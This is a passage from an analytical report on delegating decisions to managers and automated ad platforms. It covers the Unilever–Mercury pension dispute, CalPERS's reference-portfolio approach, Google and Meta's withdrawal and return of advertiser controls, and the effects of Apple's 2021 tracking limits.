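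In *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2009), Berk Sensoy found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified American share funds named an index in their prospectus that did not match what they held. A fund might hold small companies and compare itself with an index of large ones. Investors still sent more money to funds that beat the mismatched index. Pension trustees are harder to mislead than these investors because they negotiate the benchmark, but an advertiser who lets a platform define success is closer to the investors' position.

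### Unilever's pension fund against Mercury

In 2001 a London court came close to ruling on what a mandate obliges a manager to do. Mercury Asset Management, later part of Merrill Lynch, had invested for Unilever's pension fund since 1987. *The Unilever/MAM Case*, a 2002 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith, available on Mondaq, describes the agreement that took effect in January 1997. Mercury was to aim to beat the benchmark by 1 per cent a year, measured over at least three years. In normal circumstances, the return "would not be expected to be" more than 3 per cent below the benchmark in any four successive quarters.

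According to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001), the portfolio returned 9.9 per cent in 1997 against the benchmark's 17.8, and 9.8 per cent against 11.2 in the first quarter of 1998. Unilever's trustee dismissed Mercury in March 1998, when the cumulative shortfall had reached about 10.5 per cent. Although the fund had not lost money, the trustee later sued for £130 million in compensation for missed growth.

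The contract did not say how often a shortfall of more than 3 points would be acceptable, and the two sides read it differently. Klein (2001), in *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit*, reports that Unilever's lawyers wanted Mercury to be 95 per cent sure of staying within the limit, which allows one bad year in twenty. Peter Stanyer, Mercury's head of risk control, testified that Mercury had followed what he called the industry standard of one bad year in six.

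These readings imply quite different portfolios. Suppose the yearly difference from the benchmark follows a normal distribution with an average of +1 point, the target. A year more than 3 points behind the benchmark is then more than 4 points below the average. If the tracking error is 2 points, that gap is two standard deviations, and the chance of such a year is about 2 per cent. If it is 4 points, the gap is one standard deviation and the chance rises to about 16 per cent, or one in six. Unilever's figure of one in twenty corresponds to a tracking error of about 2.4 points.

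| Tracking error | Year more than 3 points behind, if the average is +1 | The same, if the average is 0 | At least one such calendar year in three, if the average is +1 | Year 7.9 or more points behind, if the average is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | 7% | 7% | less than 1 in 200,000 |
| 2.4 points | 5% | 11% | 14% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 points | 16% | 23% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 6 points | 25% | 31% | 58% | 7% |

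Stanyer conceded two further points, and the arithmetic supports both. Mercury had assumed that its managers would achieve the extra 1 per cent, and he accepted that the chance of a breach was 50 per cent higher if they only matched the benchmark on average. The table shows a similar increase, from 16 to 23 per cent. Mercury had also counted calendar years, while the limit in the contract applied to any four successive quarters. Three years contain nine such periods but only three calendar years, so there are more chances to break the limit.

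The last column covers the actual 1997 shortfall of 7.9 points. If Mercury's tracking error was really 4 points, a shortfall that large would happen by chance about once in 77 years. A higher tracking error makes it much less surprising. But one year's result cannot settle whether a manager was unlucky or took too much risk, particularly when a client sues over the worst account among many. The trustee therefore had to argue about how Mercury had built the portfolio.

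The Mondaq briefing says that the fund held between 43 and 63 shares, with more than 75 per cent of the money in 20 of them. It held far more than the index did in general industrial companies, the worst-performing sector, and too little in financial companies, which did best. The manager, Alistair Lennard, was 27 when he took over the account, and Unilever said that nobody supervised him properly. PLANSPONSOR's *Risk Oversight Comes Under Fire in Unilever Trial* (2001) reports that John Richards, the head of the share team, did not monitor the risk of the whole £1 billion portfolio because he was responsible only for the £600 million in British shares.

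Mercury answered that Unilever knew its style and had objected only when the bets failed. Testimony from Unilever's side gave this some support. Wendy Mayall, the pension fund's chief investment officer, conceded that she had only "cast her eye over" an important performance report from Mercury. Hugh Stirk, a former trustee, testified that the trustees knew the fund held few shares but did not know how risky that was.

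Competition also led Mercury to use its discretion to take more risk, although no client had asked for it. BBC News' *Sainsbury mulls suing Merrill* (2001) reports that after 1993 Mercury deliberately increased the risks its managers took so that its performance could compete with that of rival firms.

Merrill Lynch settled on 5 December 2001, during the trial, without admitting liability. It did not disclose the sum, but press estimates ranged from "well over £50m" at the BBC to about £70 million elsewhere. Since the judge never ruled, the case set no precedent. Unilever's choice of firm may not have been the whole problem. The trade site Just Food reported that Unilever hired JP Morgan's investment arm to replace Mercury and dropped it after two disappointing years.

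A missed target does not by itself make a manager liable. According to *Financial services suing fund managers*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, a client has to prove that a competent manager with the same objectives would not have done so badly, and that a failing in the day-to-day management caused the loss. This requires going through the holdings in detail. CMS adds that clients of pooled funds, who share one portfolio with other investors, may receive so little information that they can hardly gather the evidence. The only other claim reported to have brought a recovery was by the pension fund of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which also settled with Mercury.

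The lasting effect was on how trustees write mandates. A government-commissioned review by Paul Myners had already recommended that they agree with each manager an explicit objective, a benchmark, risk limits, an investment approach and the period over which they would judge her. The government adopted this as best practice. The term "tracking error" is still easy to misuse, however. Euromoney applied it to Mercury's 10.5 per cent shortfall, and a risk expert quoted by PLANSPONSOR applied it to the 3 per cent tolerance. Tracking error is a standard deviation, whereas both of these figures are shortfalls over a particular period. A trustee who confuses the two measures may accept twice the risk she meant to.

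### CalPERS and the single reference portfolio

The largest recent experiment in delegating by goal is at the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), which had $635.4 billion on 30 June 2026. Its board used to set a target weight for each asset class, with a range around it. In *Asset Liability Management* (2025), CalPERS staff proposed replacing these with a reference portfolio and a limit on how far the real portfolio may depart from it. The board agreed that November, and the change took effect on 1 July 2026. The reference portfolio is 75 per cent global shares and 25 per cent US government bonds. One benchmark for the whole fund has replaced the 11 for separate asset classes. CalPERS calls this a total portfolio approach.

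The limit is 400 basis points, or 4 percentage points, of active risk. Active risk is close to tracking error, but a model estimates it in advance from the fund's holdings. Staff calculated that the old ranges together had allowed about 450 basis points, so the new limit is nominally slightly tighter. According to *CalPERS Trust Level Review* (Gilmore and Rosborough Watt, 2026), the fund was using only about 230 at the time of the proposal and 235 in June 2026. Staff expect to use 250 to 350 in the coming years.

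By the arithmetic of the Unilever case, if the staff add nothing on average and take the full 4 points of active risk, the fund will fall more than 4 points behind its reference portfolio in about one year in six. On $635 billion, that is a shortfall of more than about $25 billion. At the June 2026 level of active risk, a shortfall of more than about $15 billion would be equally likely.

CalPERS also has something like the remedy Roll proposed. Its *Trust Level Review* (2026) reports the fund's "equity equivalent exposure", an estimate of how much the portfolio falls when shares fall. Staff keep this figure between 70 and 80 per cent, and it was 74.6 per cent in June. They therefore cannot beat the reference portfolio simply by taking much more market risk, at least as far as the model can detect it. The board sets the amount of market risk when it chooses the reference portfolio. Staff estimated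 that a repeat of the 2007–09 crisis would cost a $500 billion fund $213 billion under the new arrangement, against $204 billion under the old one.

The change addresses the loss of diversification that van Binsbergen and colleagues described, since staff can now weigh an infrastructure project against a bond without regard to separate targets. It fits less well with He and Xiong's argument, because wider freedom makes it harder to tell which decisions earned the return. In the year to June 2026, for example, CalPERS's private equity returned 17.0 per cent against a benchmark of 22.4, while the fund as a whole beat its benchmark by 1.1 percentage points. A single benchmark for the whole fund would not reveal the private equity shortfall. However, board consultants still review the benchmarks of individual strategies, and staff must report on what drove performance at least twice a year.

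Under CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026), staff who exceed the limit must notify the board's investment committee, explain the cause and discuss possible responses, but they need not sell anything at once. Staff maintain the model that measures the risk, and an outside consultant reviews its methods and assumptions. According to the policy, the model's figure may differ from the fund's actual swings, partly because private assets are revalued late.

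It is too early to judge the results because CalPERS began measuring value added against the reference portfolio only in July 2026. Markets Media's *CalPERS Is First U.S. Pension to Adopt Total Portfolio Approach* cites a survey in which 26 large funds that use the approach beat funds with fixed asset targets by 1.3 per cent a year over ten years. Those funds chose the approach, and they may also have had better staff or held more shares during a long rise in the market. CalPERS staff are now considering choices that the board once made. Hedgeweek's *CalPERS considers hedge fund return 12 years after high-profile exit* reported in October 2026 that staff were exploring hedge funds again but had not decided.

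### Safeguards around the money

Both sides in the Unilever case accepted that the portfolio had fallen more than 10 points behind its benchmark, and they argued about the reasons. Institutional investors can usually rely on the return figures because of arrangements that have developed around the mandate.

A custodian, normally a bank separate from the manager, holds the shares and cash. The manager can order trades but does not hold the money. Other firms check the results. CalPERS's board hires Wilshire Associates to review performance separately from the staff, and the papers for its September 2026 meeting include an independent verifier's report. *Investment reports show fund's continued strength*, from the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, credits the performance report to the consultant Meketa and to State Street, a custodian bank.

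The law also imposes a duty of loyalty on managers. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires those who manage private pension money to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Registered robo-advisers owe the same duty, and regulators have penalised several of them for breaches. Under Britain's Pensions Act 1995, pension trustees escape liability for a manager's mistakes only if they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager is competent and is diversifying appropriately.

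An advertiser on Performance Max or Advantage+ typically has much less of this, because the seller of the ad space also bids for her and measures the results. She has to arrange any outside check herself. Her one advantage is that she can stop a campaign the same day, while a pension fund may need years to learn whether its manager is any good.

A shop owner who uses automated advertising lacks the kind of benchmark that pension trustees have. A pension fund can compare its manager's return with that of an index, and it could have bought a cheap fund that tracks the index instead. Nobody publishes an index of what a shop's $200 a day would have earned in an ordinary campaign. Her ROAS target is the return she hopes for, so she can't use it to work out what she would have earned without the software.

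## Company and court documents on the removal and return of manual controls

An advertiser without a benchmark depends on the controls she still has and the figures the platform shows her, and Google and Meta have changed both many times. Their announcements, help pages and notices to software developers give the dates of most of these changes. These documents also show whether advertisers could refuse a change, which helps in judging whether competition drove them to automate. For example, a shop that uses Performance Max because Google converted its campaign did not adopt it to keep up with a rival. The documents usually include the company's reason for a change, but that may not be the real reason, and a help page is not evidence of how a change affected advertisers' sales.

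The table lists the main changes up to December 2026 and those already announced for 2027. "Compulsory" means advertisers could not keep the old arrangement.

| Date | Control | Removed or restored | Default or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Refusing close variants of a keyword | Removed | Compulsory |
| 2018 | Exact match without searches of similar meaning | Removed | Compulsory |
| 2021 | Broad match modifier | Removed | Compulsory |
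| June 2022 | Expanded text ads | Removed for new ads | Compulsory; old ads could keep running |
| July–September 2022 | Smart Shopping and Local campaigns | Removed; converted to Performance Max | Compulsory |
| 2023 | Brand exclusions in Performance Max | Restored | Off unless the advertiser sets them |
| 2024–25 | Exclusions in Meta's detailed targeting | Removed | Compulsory |
| October 2024 | Shopping campaigns on equal terms with Performance Max | Restored | Automatic for everyone |
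| 2025 | Negative keywords, device and age controls in Performance Max | Restored | Off unless the advertiser sets them |
| 2025 | Channel, search-term and asset reports | Restored | Channel report began as a beta |
| January 2026 | Older detailed-targeting options at Meta | Removed | Compulsory |
| July 2026 | Dropping search partners and Display from Performance Max | Restored for selected buyers | Both networks on by default |
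| August 2026 | How targets work when the budget is short | Changed | Compulsory |
| September 2026 | Language targeting in Search | Removed | Compulsory |
| 2026 | Dynamic Search Ads and other older search formats | Moving into AI Max | Compulsory |
| October 2026 | Channel priorities and spending caps | Restored in part | All channels rank High by default |
| February 2027 | Old budget rule for Display in Search campaigns | Due for removal | Default changes; a setting keeps the old behaviour |
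| 2027 | Standalone Display campaigns | Moving into Demand Gen | Compulsory |

### Keywords and older campaign types at Google

The longest series of removals concerns exact match, a Google setting that limits an ad to searches matching the advertiser's keyword. In 2014 Google stopped letting advertisers exclude close variants, such as plurals and misspellings. It later began to ignore differences in word order, and in 2018 it extended exact match to searches that its software classifies as having the same meaning. A shop that bids on "running shoes" as an exact keyword may therefore pay for a click from someone who typed "trainers for jogging".

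The broad match modifier was a plus sign that advertisers put before each word a search had to contain. Google withdrew it in 2021 and treated the affected keywords as phrase match, which matches searches by the meaning of the phrase. Since the end of June 2022, advertisers have also been unable to create or edit expanded text ads, which let them fix the wording and order of their headlines. They now supply up to 15 headlines and the software picks which to show, though they can still pin a headline to a position.

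In the summer of 2022 Google converted all Smart Shopping and Local campaigns to Performance Max. Both types were already heavily automated, so their users lost little manual control, but they could no longer choose to stay out of a system that spends across more channels. In April 2025 Google announced that more than a million advertisers were using Performance Max, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max*. Because of the conversion, that figure presumably includes some who never chose it.

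In 2026 Google turned to replacing the formats that remained. It is moving older search formats, such as Dynamic Search Ads, which build ads from the advertiser's website, into AI Max, a set of automated features for Search campaigns that looks for searches beyond the advertiser's own keywords. In June Google's *Ads Developer Blog* carried notices about Dynamic Search Ads and Smart campaigns, and labelled the Smart campaigns notice a "sunset". PPC Land reports that in May Google confirmed it is retiring standalone Display campaigns and will move their inventory into Demand Gen, a campaign type for visual ads on YouTube, Gmail, Discover and elsewhere. Unlike Performance Max, Demand Gen lets an advertiser switch off each channel separately.

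Google also scheduled manual language targeting to end in September 2026 in Search campaigns and the Search part of Performance Max. Its software now infers the right language from the ad and landing page, according to *Every Google Ads Change in 2026 (Updated Weekly)* by the marketing agency Common Thread Collective.

One change kept advertisers' targets in place but altered how they work. In the five-slot example, a campaign with a budget of $47 and a ROAS target of 1.8 buys A, B and C and earns 2.0, because only the budget limits its spending. Google warns in *Changes to target based bid strategies* that campaigns doing better than their targets may drift towards them under rules that took effect in August 2026. If this campaign still spent its $47 but fell to 1.8, it would bring in about $85 of value instead of $94. Google advised advertisers with campaigns short of budget to review their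 targets by 17 August. An advertiser who set a loose target and relied on her budget to keep returns up now has to set a tighter one.

### What the court found in United States v. Google

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. The Justice Department's trial slides in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote the court's finding that the text ads product had degraded in two ways. Google gave advertisers less information in search query reports, which list the searches that triggered their ads, and advertisers "no longer can opt out of keyword matching". In the same opinion, the court found that Google had profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level.

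This is stronger evidence than a company announcement because the court had heard testimony from both sides. It establishes that advertisers were forced to give up control and that the product became worse for them in these respects.

In *Google Has Monopoly Power In The U.S. Text Ads Market*, part of their filing, the plaintiffs also tied looser matching to higher prices, arguing that Google had pulled advertisers into auctions they did not want to enter. In a second-price auction, a shop that bids $3 against a single rival at $1 pays $1. If looser matching brings in a third advertiser at $2, the shop pays $2, even if the newcomer never wanted that search. The plaintiffs cited an internal Google document that described the "Semantic Exact" launch as being in the spirit of other "coverage-increasing" changes. The phrase shows that Google's staff expected ads to appear on more searches, but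 not that they wanted higher prices, since wider matching can also bring an advertiser sales from searches she had not thought to list.

The plaintiffs then asked the court to undo both losses. According to the software vendor Karooya, they wanted the reports restored to their pre-2020 detail, including the keyword that triggered each ad, the match type, the price per click and the conversions. They also wanted a true exact match. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused both requests, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that these remedies would promote competition in search text ads (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). Karooya reports that the court also found the request for reports too broad and only loosely connected to the harms proved at trial.

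The court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it could not raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them. The order lasts six years; the plaintiffs had asked for up to ten and Google for three. A technical committee will help to enforce it, and Digiday lists reviewing the auction disclosures among the committee's tasks. The order partly addresses the worry that a seller could quietly change reserve prices after seeing a buyer's limits, although a change to one buyer's price may not count as material.

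The refusal does not overturn the finding of degradation. An antitrust remedy has to reopen a market, and better reports for existing customers do not obviously help a rival search engine. But the finding suggests that competition among advertisers may not be the only reason automation spread. Google may also have been able to withdraw controls because advertisers had no comparable alternative. An advertiser who dislikes looser matching can leave only if another search engine has similar reach, and the court described markets in which Google has "no true competitor". This reasoning applies to search text ads but not to YouTube, the Display Network or Meta, which the finding did not cover.

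### Detailed targeting at Meta

Detailed targeting lets an advertiser on Facebook or Instagram choose an audience by interests, behaviour and other characteristics. Meta has been merging and removing these targeting options for years. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that any ad set (a group of ads with a common audience) still using a withdrawn option would stop running from 15 January 2026. Meta said it removed earlier options because advertisers seldom used them, they were too granular, or they concerned subjects people might find sensitive.

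Meta gave a different reason for removing exclusions, which let an advertiser name the kinds of people who should not see her ad. It reported that the median cost per conversion was 22.6 per cent lower when campaigns ran without them. Even if the comparison was fair, the figure is more relevant to an ordinary shop than to a business that excludes people for a reason the conversion count misses. A firm that sells accounting software might exclude students because they sign up for free trials and never pay. Without the exclusion, it gets more sign-ups at a lower cost each, but no more sales.

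### Controls that Google gave back

Google's first important concession on Performance Max was to add brand exclusions in 2023, which let advertisers stop the software from buying ads on searches for their own names. AdExchanger describes advertisers as horrified that it had been doing so.

Google next changed how it chooses between campaigns that advertise the same product. Performance Max had automatically taken precedence over a standard Shopping campaign in the same account, a rule that Google's product team explained to Search Engine Journal when the format was new. Advertisers could therefore hardly run the two side by side to see which did better. Google ended the rule from October 2024, according to an email reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Won't Take Priority Over Standard Shopping* (2024). The campaign with the higher Ad Rank, the score used to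 order ads, now enters the auction. Google said that this matched its other campaign types and made testing less complex, and it expected a neutral or positive effect on results.

In 2025 Google gave control back to advertisers faster. *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*, its announcement of 7 August 2025, covers campaign-level negative keywords (terms that stop an ad from appearing), lists of them that apply to several campaigns, targeting by device and age, a beta for gender targeting, and search-term reports for every Performance Max campaign. The negative keywords apply only to Search and Shopping. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* gives the limit as 10,000 per campaign and explains that negative keywords do not cover close variants. An advertiser who buys the exact keyword "running shoes" also gets searches of similar meaning, but blocking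 "running shoes" does not block those searches. To block misspellings of a brand, an advertiser has to use a brand exclusion.

By January 2026 advertisers could keep one list of blocked websites and videos for the whole account. In July, PPC Land reports, Google let selected buyers opt out of search partners and the Display Network in Performance Max, both of which had been compulsory. A spokesperson called it a pilot and declined to say when others would get it. Google's representatives turned down requests from buyers at three agencies, while other buyers found the options in their accounts without notice. Household income exclusions appeared in one European account the same month. PPC Land interprets these concessions partly as a response to competition from advertising in ChatGPT, but Google has not stated this motive.

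### The dispute over channel figures

Until 2025, Performance Max did not show advertisers how much of their budget went to Search, YouTube or the Display Network. Search Engine Land's *Google says Performance Max ‘intentionally’ doesn’t show channel-specific KPIs* reported in 2024 that when an advertiser asked why, a Google spokesperson said the company left the figures out on purpose because the average ROAS or CPA of one channel "can actually be misleading". The spokesperson was referring to the difference between average and marginal return, and added that the best channel in one auction may not be the best in another.

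This is right as arithmetic. Suppose a campaign spends $100 on Search and gets $600 of sales, and spends $100 on YouTube and gets $250. Another $50 would bring $100 of sales from YouTube but only $50 from Search, where the shop has already reached most of the people looking for its products. A manager who sees average returns of 6.0 and 2.5 will probably put the extra money into Search and miss out on $50 of sales.

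The argument is weaker as a reason to hide the figures. Google prominently displays the average return of a whole campaign, which has the same defect, and it also shows ordinary Search advertisers the average return on Search. Because the argument concerns ratios, it doesn't justify withholding the amount spent on each channel. An advertiser may want that amount for other reasons, such as to find out how much went to partner websites she considers worthless.

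Advertisers objected mainly over trust. Julie Bacchini, who runs the agency Neptune Moon, paraphrased Google's answer as a refusal to show people numbers because they might get the wrong idea, and summed it up as "Trust us to always do what's best." Search Engine Land reported that others suspected disclosure would make it harder for Google to promote automation. No available document confirms this, and Google's conduct fits both that suspicion and Google's own explanation.

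Google reversed itself in April 2025 and announced Performance Max reports on channels, search terms and creative assets. Tal Akabas, a product director for Google Ads, told AdExchanger that advertisers would see impressions, clicks, conversions and cost for each channel. He said the long delay came from a worry that advertisers would misinterpret the figures or not know what to do with them, and that Google had wanted Performance Max to help them branch out from buying one channel at a time. AdExchanger observed that there was no privacy reason for the secrecy. In its view, Google had to decide how much it could reveal without advertisers abandoning the product. Akabas came close to conceding part of this, since a product meant to move people out of familiar channels is easier to sell if they cannot see which channel their money went to.

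Google's *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization* still contains the company's original warning that a channel's average "doesn't tell the full story". Google now presents the figures with that warning attached, which it could have done in 2024.

The channel performance report also has limits that were not part of the dispute. According to Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max*, its data begin on 6 June 2025, so advertisers cannot use it to review earlier years. It divides attributed conversions among channels, using the attribution model the advertiser has chosen, but does not separate out the incremental ones. In a spring 2026 version of the help page, Google told advertisers that they could not directly control a channel's share of the budget. It suggested that those who disliked a channel supply material suited to the channels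 they preferred, improve their audience signals or exclude particular sites.

### Channel priorities and spending caps

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* reports that Google tested a more direct control in August 2026. This slider let some advertisers mark a channel as worth more or less to them, and came with a warning that moving it would "directly impact your performance". On 14 October Google announced a simpler version for general use. *Google Ads lets advertisers limit Display and partner spend by percentage* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two settings. Advertisers can rank a channel High or Low, and the software pays for the High channels before passing on what is left. They can also cap a Low channel at a percentage of the average daily budget.

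Performance Max groups Search, YouTube, Maps, Gmail and Discover into one block called "Google channels", so advertisers can rank only search partners and the Display Network separately. They cannot put YouTube below Search, for example. Everything starts at High priority, and nothing changes until they lower something. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Performance Max Setup Now With Channel Prioritization & Promo Mode* that by November the setting had appeared on the screen where advertisers create a Performance Max campaign.

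*Channel prioritization* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a ranking generally changes nothing in a campaign that has a CPA or ROAS target and enough budget, because the software already buys every slot that fits the target. When the budget does run out, a ranking can lose the advertiser sales. Suppose she has the same five slots to choose from, a budget of $47 and no target, and that slot C is on the Display Network and the others are on Google Search. Without a ranking, the software buys A, B and C for $94 of value. If she ranks Display Low, it spends $43 on A, B, D and E for $78 of value, and the remaining $4 is not enough to buy C. But this comparison relies on the platform's prediction that C is worth $40. If she has good reason to think that such a slot brings in less than $24, she is better off with the ranking.

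A channel's share of spending can exceed its cap. In *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels*, Nordqvist (2026) gives the example of a 10 per cent cap on a $200 daily budget, which sets a target of $20. If the campaign spends only $100 that day, the target is still $20, or 20 per cent of actual spending. Google calls the caps "best-effort" and warns that spending may occasionally exceed them. Unlike the rankings, the caps apply to campaigns with plenty of budget.

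Google's statements about these controls were inconsistent at first. Two days after the launch, Ginny Marvin, the company's liaison to advertisers, wrote that software developers could already set the controls through the Google Ads API, the interface that lets other programs manage campaigns. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%* that Google's help page still listed this as coming soon. Marvin also wrote that advertisers could test the controls in Google's experiments tool, which went beyond the documentation, and that Performance Max advertisers could set spending on search partners to zero. The help page defines a cap of 0 per cent as no spending, but Google also states there that caps in general are not guaranteed. These details matter to an agency with hundreds of accounts because a manager account cannot set priorities for its clients,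 and the API would be the obvious way around that. Help pages can lag behind the product or run ahead of it, so dates taken from them should be treated with caution.

Since 2013 advertisers have been able to run a Search campaign on the Display Network too, with Google dividing the budget by its own rule. Under the October announcement, that rule ends in February 2027. Because every channel ranks High unless someone changes it, Search and Display will apparently then have equal priority in a Search campaign with Display switched on. An advertiser who wants to keep the old arrangement has to rank Display Low and enter a cap of 50 per cent.

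## Apple's 2021 tracking limits as a natural experiment

Google and Meta chose when to remove each control, so it is hard to tell what advertisers would have done otherwise. In April 2021, Apple made purchases on iPhones much harder to trace back to ads. This was closer to an experiment, because advertisers and ad platforms had no say in the change and it affected some of them far more than others. It may also have pushed advertisers towards automated campaigns, since they could hardly manage bids and audiences by hand using results they no longer saw.

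### What Apple changed

Each iPhone has an identifier for advertisers (IDFA), a code that apps could read by default until 2021. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main uses. Platforms used it to follow a person's activity across apps and guess what she might buy, and to connect sales to ads. If she clicked on an ad for Nike shoes on Instagram and bought them in Nike's app, Nike sent Meta a record of the purchase with the code, which Meta used to match the purchase to her click.

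Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) policy took effect with iOS 14.5 in late April 2021. It requires an app to ask permission, through a standard prompt, before tracking the user's "activity across other companies' apps and websites". If the user refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier. Owners updated their phones gradually until June, when Apple began urging them to update. Press reports and analytics firms put the refusal rate at 80 to 85 per cent. PPC Land cites an estimate that the share of trackable users in the United States fell from 72.6 to 17.9 per cent.

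Three replacements have filled part of the gap. The first is a set of aggregated reports from Apple. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) explains how they work for apps. The developer sorts new users into buckets, for example by how much they have spent, and Apple reports how many users from each campaign fell into each bucket. A game studio can learn that a campaign brought in 30 paying players, but not who they were.

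The second replacement bypasses the phone. The shop's own server sends the platform a record of each purchase, usually with a scrambled email address or phone number that the platform tries to match to an account. Businesses still share a great deal of data in this and other ways. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta, which already used such data to personalise ads, now also uses it to choose what people see in their feeds and to inform its AI's answers.

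The third is the modelled conversion, an estimate of purchases that the platform cannot observe. According to Aridor and colleagues, Meta replaced observed conversions with modelled ones for users who had refused tracking. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on an ad and 1,000 iPhone users click it. Only 200 of them allow tracking, and 10 of those buy. If the platform assumes that the other 800 buy at the same rate, it adds 40 sales and reports 50, at a CPA of $20. If they really buy at 3 per cent, the true total is 34 and the true CPA is about $29. A good model would try to correct for such differences, but the shop has no list of the 40 estimated buyers to check.

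Leaving the estimate out would be worse, because the platform would report 10 sales at a cost of $100 each, and auto-bidding software with a CPA target of $30 would cut its bids on a profitable campaign. Since the software bids using the reported sales, a mistake in the model changes what the advertiser pays as well as what she sees on her dashboard.

### Who was more exposed

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people more than others, as a deliberate experiment would. Apple's change did not apply to Android phones, which kept their advertising code on by default. It also makes a better natural experiment than most privacy rules because Apple wrote one prompt for every app and could remove any app that did not show it. Websites, in contrast, have complied unevenly with the European Union's data protection law and designed their own consent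 banners.

A shop with mostly iPhone customers lost more data than one with mostly Android customers. On Meta, campaigns aimed at purchases depended on data from outside the platform, while campaigns aimed at clicks did not, because Meta counts clicks itself. Google lost less data than Meta. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* attributes this to Google's range of services, such as Search, YouTube and Maps, where it can still follow users without Apple's advertising identifier.

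Researchers usually compare the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. If sales grow by 5 per cent at exposed shops and by 20 per cent at less exposed ones, the estimated effect is a loss of 12.5 per cent (1.05 divided by 1.20 is 0.875), even though sales grew in both groups. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Apple's change. Aridor and colleagues found that they did so in the year before it. But that year fell during the pandemic, when people bought more online than usual, and shops that relied on Instagram ads may have suffered more than others when the pandemic ended.

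### What the lost data was worth

Aridor and colleagues first tested whether Meta's ads got worse. They could not rely on Meta's count of sales, because Apple's change would have lowered it even if real sales had not fallen. Instead, they compared click-through rates, the share of ad views that lead to a click, for purchase-optimised and click-optimised campaigns run by the same advertisers. The rate for purchase-optimised campaigns fell by about half a percentage point, or 37 per cent, relative to the click-optimised ones, from a starting level of 1.4 per cent. Clicks are only an indirect measure of sales, but Apple's change did not affect how Meta counts clicks.

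In the 2024 draft, the advertisers that depended most on Meta then shifted roughly 5 percentage points of their online advertising budget to Google, while TikTok gained nothing. These advertisers also lost sales, mainly because they found fewer new customers. In a smaller group of shops whose order records the researchers could see, orders from new customers fell by 28.5 per cent at the more dependent shops relative to the less dependent ones, while orders from returning customers showed no statistically significant change.

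The size of the loss in total revenue is much less certain. The draft put it at 39 per cent for firms more dependent on Meta, relative to the others. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, the version published in *Management Science*, gives 8 to 40 per cent, depending on the method. The University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025) describes its data as weekly advertising figures from 1,221 companies and sales figures from 773 online retailers.

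The draft's data give a reason to prefer the lower part of that range. The median retailer got only about 1 per cent of its revenue from visits that came directly from Facebook or Instagram, and the average was 4 per cent. The "high exposure" group was every retailer above the median. For these firms to lose 39 per cent of all revenue because Meta's ads got worse, the ads must have caused many more sales than those from direct visits. This is possible, since someone may see an ad on Instagram and later find the shop through Google. But the estimate may also include losses that small online shops relying on Meta suffered for other reasons. In the draft, the whole loss fell on firms with below-median revenue, and larger firms showed no significant change.

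A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, ran one inside Meta with more than 70,000 advertisers. In live campaigns that Meta was optimising for purchases, they randomly withheld the ads from some users, who instead saw the ad that came second in the auction. The difference in purchases between the two groups gave the number of customers gained because of the ads. For a small part of each campaign's traffic, they set the software to look for people likely to click, which requires no data from outside Meta, and again withheld the ads from a random group.

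The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 with the outside data, and would rise 31 per cent to $49.93 after the median loss in effectiveness. At those prices, $1,000 brings in about 26 new customers with the data and 20 without it. Small advertisers lost disproportionately. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, a set of slides from 2023, also covers purchases six months later and puts the extra cost of a long-term customer without the data at 16 per cent.

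The experiment tested a larger change than Apple's. It removed purchase data for everyone in the test group, including Android users, and had the software optimise for clicks instead. Under Apple's policy, Meta kept optimising for purchases with whatever data remained, so Aridor and colleagues argue that the experiment probably overstates the effect of ATT. The experiment also held ad prices and rivals' behaviour fixed. Two of its four researchers worked at Meta, according to their 2022 draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. Meta was publicly opposing Apple's policy and had an interest in a large estimate, although random assignment leaves less room for bias than choosing comparison groups does.

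In *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2024) combined Meta's advertiser data with American labour statistics to look for effects on whole industries. They found that industries more exposed to Apple's change ended up with lower ad spending, fewer business establishments and higher prices. If this is right, cheap targeting had helped small sellers enter markets and compete.

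### Studies that found smaller effects

App developers seem to have coped much better than small shops. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, revised June 2026) compared all apps in Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change. The number of apps in Apple's store dipped and quickly rebounded, and the study found no meaningful change in user engagement or ratings. It measured app survival and ratings, but not developers' earnings.

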